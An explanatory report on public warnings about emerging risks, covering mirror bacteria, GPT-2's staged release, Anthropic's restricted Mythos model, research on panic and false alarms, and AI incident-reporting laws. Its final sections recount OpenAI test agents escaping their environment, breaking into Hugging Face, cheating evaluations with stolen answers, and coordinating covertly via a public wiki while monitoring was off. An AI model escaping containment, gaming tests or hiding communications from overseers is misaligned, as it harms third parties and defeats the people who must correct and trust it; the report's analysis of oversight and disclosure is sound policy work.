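The group seems to have searched sincerely for counterarguments, but the signatures are not a fair sample of expert opinion, since scientists who remained unconvinced had little reason to sign. Some signers gave up their own projects because of the warning, which is better evidence than the signatures and makes the warning hard to dismiss as self-promotion. Adamala, for example, chose not to renew her grant and ended her laboratory's work on mirror cells.

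### Why the authors went public

The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024) briefly explains why it was released. Its authors admit that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive development, and they do not think that is always the best way to deal with a threat, but they give two reasons for publishing in this case.

Well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria. Several funders had supported work toward making them, and that work would probably have continued without a warning. A warning given only to security agencies would not have reached the chemists and biologists whose separate projects were making mirror bacteria more feasible.

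The second is that a malicious group could do little with the warning for now. Creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which took about 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anyone who tried would need a large budget, skilled collaborators and specialized suppliers, who can refuse to help if they know about the danger.

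The rationale mentions no redacted passages. Nobody has a working method for making mirror bacteria, so the authors had none to remove. They described in general terms which advances would bring mirror bacteria closer, because funders need to know which steps to avoid. That description will become more hazardous as the technology improves, and nobody can withdraw it. The authors respond that the barriers to making mirror bacteria will erode anyway, so society should agree on limits before then.

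| | H5N1 papers | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| State of the work when the public heard | Two laboratories had made the viruses and written up the results | Nobody can make a mirror organism |
| Who heard first | A scientific conference and two journals, followed by the US board | Experts in several fields, followed by governments and funders |
| What was still undecided | Whether and how to publish the methods | Whether anyone should do the research |
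| What a malicious reader would gain | Possibly a usable method | Little in the near term, by the authors' account |
| What outsiders could check | Very little until publication | The published reasoning, but not the behavior of an actual mirror organism |

Timing explains most of the difference. In the H5N1 case, details that might help a surveillance laboratory might also help an attacker, and the only choice left was who could read them. The mirror life group could publish a long and detailed argument because it stopped well short of giving instructions. But because the group warned so early, nobody could test its central claim directly, which made the warning much easier to call premature.

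### The critics

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made that charge as soon as the warning appeared. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argued that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with ordinary ones and not survive well, and he doubted the value of an alarm so far ahead of any threat. He later told Ornes that among possible harms to humanity this was "about position 382 on my list", but he wanted the discussion to continue.

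Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others fear that a broad moratorium would block useful medicines. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, and unlike an organism, a single molecule cannot reproduce. Michael Kay, a University of Utah biochemist who develops such drugs, signed the warning but shares some of this concern. He worries that people will come to associate the word "mirror" with danger.

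The warning recommended no new limits on mirror molecules for research and medicine. Zhu's objection therefore applies less to its recommendations than to how a nervous funder or legislator might react to the headlines.

Other critics question the biology, pointing out that some carbohydrates already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including in germs, and that immune systems can recognize both. Experts at the UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) roundtable noted that mismatched shapes might also stop a mirror bacterium from attacking its host's cells. They thought some current antibiotics could treat an infection, though not an infected ecosystem. According to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), later computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested that few existing antibiotics would work.

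The experts also disagree about when mirror bacteria could become possible. The scientists who issued the warning expect that it could happen within 10 to 30 years, while the British roundtable reported some consensus that it would take "at least decades". The two estimates overlap, and the roundtable did not rule out a breakthrough that would shorten the time.

These objections undermine the more dramatic claims that followed the warning, such as the claim that mirror microbes could end all life on Earth. They don't refute the warning itself, because its authors claimed only that widespread harm was plausible. Researchers can test parts of the argument with ordinary bacteria and single mirror molecules, without building anything dangerous. *Microbial Primer* (2026) recommends this indirect research and advises against direct experiments.

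### Where to stop

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that, on present evidence, nobody should make a mirror organism. At a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two people who co-wrote the warning reported in Think Global Health later that year that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

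Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and organizers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. The main British public funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

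The agreement is not complete. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) describes a Biophysical Society of Japan symposium where one speaker presented estimates of the economic benefits of making mirror life and others discussed the risks and possible regulation. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed even a narrow moratorium on work that leads directly to a mirror organism.

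Researchers disagree about how far research may go short of creating mirror bacteria. The group that issued the warning proposed banning efforts to create the bacteria, preventing the production of complete sets of certain components, and considering controls on the sale of some materials. Adamala and others also want research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins, but Zhu wants to develop one because it might produce medicines more efficiently.

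The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on mirror life in September 2025. According to the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), individual speakers said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, and called for clear technical milestones at which researchers would pause and reassess. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be one such milestone. Another speaker thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

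The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that the warning's authors had helped found, requested the workshop, and Coefficient Giving and other donors paid for it. Coefficient Giving had also funded some of Esvelt's early research. These ties don't make the warning wrong, and the workshop gave skeptics plenty of opportunity to make their case. But because one funder has supported much of the effort, research by people with no connection to that funder would be particularly valuable.

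Sana Zakaria, who studies emerging technology at the research institute RAND Europe, told Ireland that many people in these discussions feel it is too early to act, and asked what signs would show that the time had come. The British roundtable had named a synthetic cell made from ordinary molecules as one prerequisite for mirror life. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota announced that it had made simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce, as Frueh reported in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells*. These cells are much simpler than bacteria and are not mirror life, but researchers and governments had not agreed beforehand whether such a result should prompt any action.

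## False alarms: GPT-2 and research on how people respond to warnings

OpenAI's 2019 warning about its language model GPT-2 is easier to judge than the warning about mirror life, because nobody will know for years whether that one came too early. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics considered the warning a false alarm, while defenders thought the episode was useful practice for handling more dangerous models.

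### Withholding GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given the start of a passage, the model generated a continuation. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented samples that could almost pass for human writing, although good ones usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The company feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

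On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It told everyone about the risk at once but withheld the full model, the training code and the data, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It admitted that other researchers could build something similar, and mainly hoped to give people time to discuss the consequences.

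In May the company turned the experiment into a staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size that month and a half-size version in August, and shared larger versions with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the partners' work and the good uses people had found for the smaller versions made the company more confident about releasing the rest.

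OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it, and released the full model in November.

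### A false alarm or a rehearsal

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics who study language at first reacted mostly negatively. Many thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up the claims. As with the bird flu papers, outsiders lacked what they needed to check the warning.

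The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release did little good in itself, because others could easily copy the work, but might set a useful precedent.

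The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the warning was a false alarm, because until November anyone who wanted to abuse GPT-2 had only the weaker versions. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. But other groups had released larger models since August, which left less reason to withhold GPT-2. If the warning was a false alarm, it did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for a model that some of them could have built, and OpenAI had said from the start that it was not sure the decision was right.

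A staged release also works only if nobody leaks the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use it only on a hosted system, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos

After GPT-2, most AI companies stopped withholding models and instead released them after testing and adding safeguards, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic, which Clark had since co-founded, returned to withholding on April 7, 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them.

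Anthropic offered much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It reported thousands of serious weaknesses, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but added that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

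The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently and found that it succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that the test systems lacked many of the defenses of real ones. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said that many of his colleagues saw roughly what they had expected. Outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust at first, because about 99 percent of the weaknesses had not yet been repaired and publishing them would have helped attackers.

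In June Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares just over a week earlier, which gave critics a commercial explanation for the change. Anthropic said it now trusted its safeguards, which block risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and usually pass them to a weaker model. The quick release does not show that the first warning was false, because the public version had safeguards against the abilities that had worried Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, eventually released the model it had warned about.

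### Do people panic?

A premature alarm could cause panic, make people ignore later warnings, or lead legislators to pass hasty rules. Officials often cite the risk of panic as a reason to stay quiet, as the prefect in Rouen did when he delayed the sirens during the chemical fire.

Sociologists have studied behavior in disasters since the 1950s and have seldom found panic. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first, defined panic as flight in which people lose their self-control and ignore ordinary social ties. He thought it required particular conditions, such as a belief that the last way out was closing. *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke 2003) sums up the research by calling panic "quite rare at least in the United States". Schneier's *Elite Panic* quotes an interview in which the writer Rebecca Solnit says that Quarantelli and other leading researchers came away very confident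 in ordinary people and deeply critical of the authorities.

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that officials and other powerful people fear panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis than as a measured result.

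*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of the research, reports that fear of panic has led officials to withhold information. It also says that exaggerated beliefs about looting and disorder after Hurricane Katrina helped authorities justify a coercive response instead of a humanitarian one, and that this response led to many more deaths.

This is strong evidence against keeping a fire or a gas leak secret to prevent a stampede, but weaker evidence about other kinds of alarm. In a bank run, a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw first, so a sound bank can fail even if its depositors stay calm. A warning about weak encryption, like those of late 2026, could conceivably have a similar effect. People can also be harmed by calmly following instructions, as frail patients were in the Fukushima evacuation.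 The reaction to Mythos was orderly, at least in its first weeks. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified.

### Do people stop listening?

In Aesop's fable, villagers ignore a shepherd boy's cry of "Wolf!" because his earlier cries were false. Researchers have looked for this effect in tornado warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs in the warned area while the warning is in effect. This share is called the false alarm ratio.

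In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used data on tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 to estimate how the share of local warnings that were false alarms affected casualties, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. But they inferred how people behaved from the casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

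In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had just had a tornado warning, finishing within a month of each event. The odds that a resident had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 5 percent lower for each extra percentage point in the county's false alarm ratio, and about 39 percent lower for ten extra points.

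Yet the residents did not know how often their warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. They may have become less responsive without counting the false alarms, or the counties may have differed in a way the survey did not measure. Few of the people contacted took part, and the researchers urged "significant caution" about the result.

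*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. The two studies are hard to reconcile. Trainor and colleagues' results, extrapolated across the whole range, imply that raising the false alarm ratio from 0 to 100 percent would cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 86 percent. In Lim and colleagues' data, the same change was associated with odds 1.8 times as high in one pair of surveys and 1.3 times as high in the other, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

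When Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms would affect them, 44 percent said they would be more critical of later warnings, but 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Many felt relieved and grateful when no tornado came. What people say about their future behavior is weak evidence, though, and surveys can give conflicting results. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), which also used a survey, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service and a weaker intention to respond.

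Experiments avoid the problem of differences between counties because researchers can assign false alarms at random. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people use forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. They found only a moderate cry-wolf effect among 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

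In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) ran a similar online experiment with members of the British public. In each round, participants saw the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60 percent or higher, and chose how much to pay for protection. For nine rounds, some participants received forecasts that exaggerated the danger, so about 57 percent of their warnings were false, compared with 28 percent for those who received accurate forecasts. The extra false alarms made people pay less for protection after a warning, but the stated probability had a much larger effect on how much they paid.

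The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real but small in experiments, and uncertain outside them. The experiments suggest that developers can limit it by giving a probability instead of announcing that disaster is coming. Silence can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with failures to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and elsewhere. Later assessments judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption never came, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism.

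Warnings about technology differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect of false alarms stronger or weaker. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, and the agency that issues it has nothing to sell. An AI company's warning may go untested for years, and people may discount it from the start because they suspect a commercial motive.

### Do legislators rush?

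The American swine flu program of 1976 is a well-known example of hasty policy. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress hurriedly passed a law making the federal government liable for injuries from the vaccine. Days earlier, an unexplained pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, had killed people who attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia and revived fears of swine flu.

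More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the program in December because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis. They had good reason to prepare a vaccine but could have stored it until the virus spread. The alarm came from government scientists and reached the public through elected officials, so letting officials decide what to tell people doesn't prevent overreaction.

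The recombinant DNA warning was another alarm about epidemics that never came, but it did not produce a rushed law. The NIH spent almost two years on its guidelines and later relaxed them, and Congress considered bills on the research but passed none. GPT-2 did not produce a rushed law either. Clark testified to Congress about it in June 2019, and companies went on setting their own release policies. GPT-2 is weaker evidence, though, because few legislators were under pressure to act.

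The NIH could change its precautions one experiment at a time, whereas the swine flu program committed the government to vaccinating everyone before anyone knew whether the virus would spread. A developer that warns early can reduce the danger of bad rules by asking for measures that are easy to reverse and saying what evidence would justify dropping them.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A warning can be worthwhile even if it will probably turn out to be false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to an alarm, the response costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

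Roulston and Smith modeled how warnings should change if people comply less as false alarms become more common. In a simple case where responding costs very little, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rose to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather. But that case treats every forecast probability as equally common. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5 percent. Many technological disasters are probably closer to the second case.

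A similar calculation can compare telling the public with telling only the government. A warning is worth giving if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *r* is the share of *L* that the warning would avert. *C* is the loss caused by the warning itself, including any disruption, and *D* is the loss from reduced credibility if the danger turns out not to be real.

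Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 1,000. A public warning averts 60 percent of that loss but causes a loss of 20, plus another 30 in credibility if it is wrong. A confidential report to the government averts 30 percent but causes a loss of 5, plus another 6 if it is wrong. If *p* is 10 percent, the public warning averts an expected loss of 60 and causes one of 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47, a net gain of 13. The confidential report averts an expected loss of 30 and causes one of 10.4, a net gain of 19.6.

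| Chance that the danger is real | Net gain from telling the public | Net gain from telling only the government | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −37.4 | −4.9 | Tell nobody |
| 5% | −18.5 | 4.3 | Tell only the government |
| 10% | 13.0 | 19.6 | Tell only the government |
| 20% | 76.0 | 50.2 | Tell the public |

With these values, telling only the government is best when *p* is between about 3.6 and 12 percent, and telling the public is best above that. The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the government averts after receiving the report. If it averts only a tenth, telling it alone is never best, because a public warning does better whenever a confidential report would be worthwhile. Telling the government alone can be best only if it averts at least about 13 percent of the loss.

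If false alarms do not reduce credibility at all, *D* is zero for both kinds of warning, and telling only the government is best between about 1.7 and 5 percent. Doubling *D* for both raises that range to about 5.4 to 18 percent. Evidence that the cry-wolf effect is weak is therefore a reason to tell the public sooner.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Misuse.** If publishing the warning also caused an expected 50 units of harm by helping attackers, the point at which telling the public becomes best would rise from 12 to about 27 percent. Leaving out the dangerous details would lower it again.
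- **The cost of silence.** A developer that knew of a real danger and said nothing loses credibility as well. Counting that loss would favor warning at lower probabilities.
- **Changes over time.** *Socio-meteorology* (2021) models trust in flood warnings as something that rises and falls with recent successes and failures, so one false alarm can reduce the benefit of the next warning. Staged disclosure would also combine two options that the model treats as separate choices.
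- **Public pressure.** A public warning may make the government act on information it would otherwise have ignored, so the benefits of telling the two audiences are not independent.
- **Fairness.** The model adds everyone's gains and losses together, which is the method Hansson criticized. It could favor secrecy even when the people kept in the dark bear all the risk.

The developer also has to estimate *p*, and experts can disagree widely about it, as they did over H5N1. A company that would lose sales by warning people has a reason to choose a low estimate, and nobody outside can challenge that estimate until the company discloses it.

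## AI reporting laws and the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Recent laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report their worst incidents confidentially to officials. An early test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

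### What the public sees and what officials see

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

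With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Incident reports are confidential. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model used inside the company. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

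The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but residents cannot get them through a public records request. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. Someone living near the site of an incident might therefore wait a year to read about it, and might not recognize it from the summary.

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 chiefly require developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to KPMG. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that New York's governor had the RAISE Act amended to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois also became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

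| Law | What the public can read | What officials receive in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, a risk summary for each new frontier model, and a yearly anonymized summary of incidents from 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar frameworks and model reports, and a yearly report from a new state office | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
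| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Similar accounts of safety practices | Critical safety incidents. Independent auditors must also examine large developers every year |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, with fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, if publishing them is necessary to reduce severe risks | Full frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

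Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

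California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Accord is not a statute, and it gives nobody outside the companies a legal right to the auditors' findings.

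### The evidence dilemma

California's lawmakers wanted reports partly because they did not know what else to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in precautions that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had a similar problem.

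SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, officials check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. This is a form of information feedback, except that much of the information goes only to officials.

Incident reporting can work only if companies report the events that others could learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. This includes near misses, which give lawmakers evidence while they can still act on it. The Hugging Face breach showed how much the state laws leave out by mostly excluding near misses.

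### From the first signs to the full report

Hugging Face made the first public disclosure of the breach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, the company said that an autonomous AI system had broken in earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It did not know whose AI was responsible.

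On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Other AI executives soon asked for more detail. By July 24 neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the investigation was ongoing.

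OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it made most of the dates public on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents going online without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
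| July 11 | The agents got into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face told the public |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents and connect them to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups published their reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. OpenAI admitted that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

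Once OpenAI had made the connection, it went public faster than any of these laws would have required. Counting from the alert on July 19, California's law would have given it until August 3 to file a report, which would have been confidential. But OpenAI had less to gain from silence than usual, because the victim had already published its account and gone to the police, and investigators were looking for the culprit.

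### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, though only California's was in force in July. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
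- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the breach. The first three kinds of event require actual harm far more severe than the breach caused. Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited. The developer must report the remaining kind, deception, only if several conditions all hold.

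Whether the models deceived OpenAI depends partly on what counts as deception, which is hard to settle even when a person is accused of it. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means they could find to complete the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

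The exception for evaluations probably would not have excused OpenAI. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, the company was not testing whether its models would attack a real business.

They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The models' ability to hack without human direction makes them more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. The intrusion hurt nobody, which is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone could reply that the breach showed OpenAI's controls failing as well as its models' skill, and that a more capable model might do far worse after the same failure. The statute doesn't say how close the link to a catastrophe has to be.

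Requiring all three of these conditions makes a report much less likely. Suppose a company's lawyers think each condition has an independent 60 percent chance of being met. The chance that all three are met is then 0.6³, or about 22 percent, so the lawyers could honestly advise that no report is due.

California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. That would have avoided the argument about deception, but not the one about catastrophic risk.

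The definition defeats part of the law's purpose, because a developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception or pointed to a catastrophic risk until somebody has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require it beforehand. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a safety or security failure. The Hugging Face breach would meet all three criteria.

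Even a mandatory report would have told officials little. California requires only a short description, while Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders were asking in July, such as how long the breach went undetected and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. OpenAI answered both in its August report. Its alert came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and there had been signs since May. OpenAI also disclosed that it had not been running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning during these tests, and that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Other developers can use that finding to decide which of their own tests to monitor.

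### Europe's wider duty and its exemption

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv does not say when, which matters because the Code allows only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that it probably did not have to be reported, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing models before they go on the market. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

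The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), but the Act does not specify what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. A research exemption makes sense when only the researchers are at risk, but much less sense once a model has broken into another company's systems. A court might still hold that the text protects OpenAI.

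The difficulty is likely to recur because developers usually use their most capable models internally before outsiders can try them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A law that applies only from release misses this period. SB 53's summaries of internal risks are meant to cover it, but only officials receive them.

### The edits to a German wiki

While signs of trouble accumulated inside OpenAI, other agents of the company were editing public websites. They used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, to leave one another answers and tips for cheating on their tests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes the timeline that four independent researchers reconstructed from the site's records. The agents began posting there on May 24, and a volunteer moderator started deleting their pages on June 2. From June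 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a last burst in early July.

The public learned of this on September 4, when the researchers published their findings. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four unnamed people told Reuters that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but the denial did not address when the company knew.

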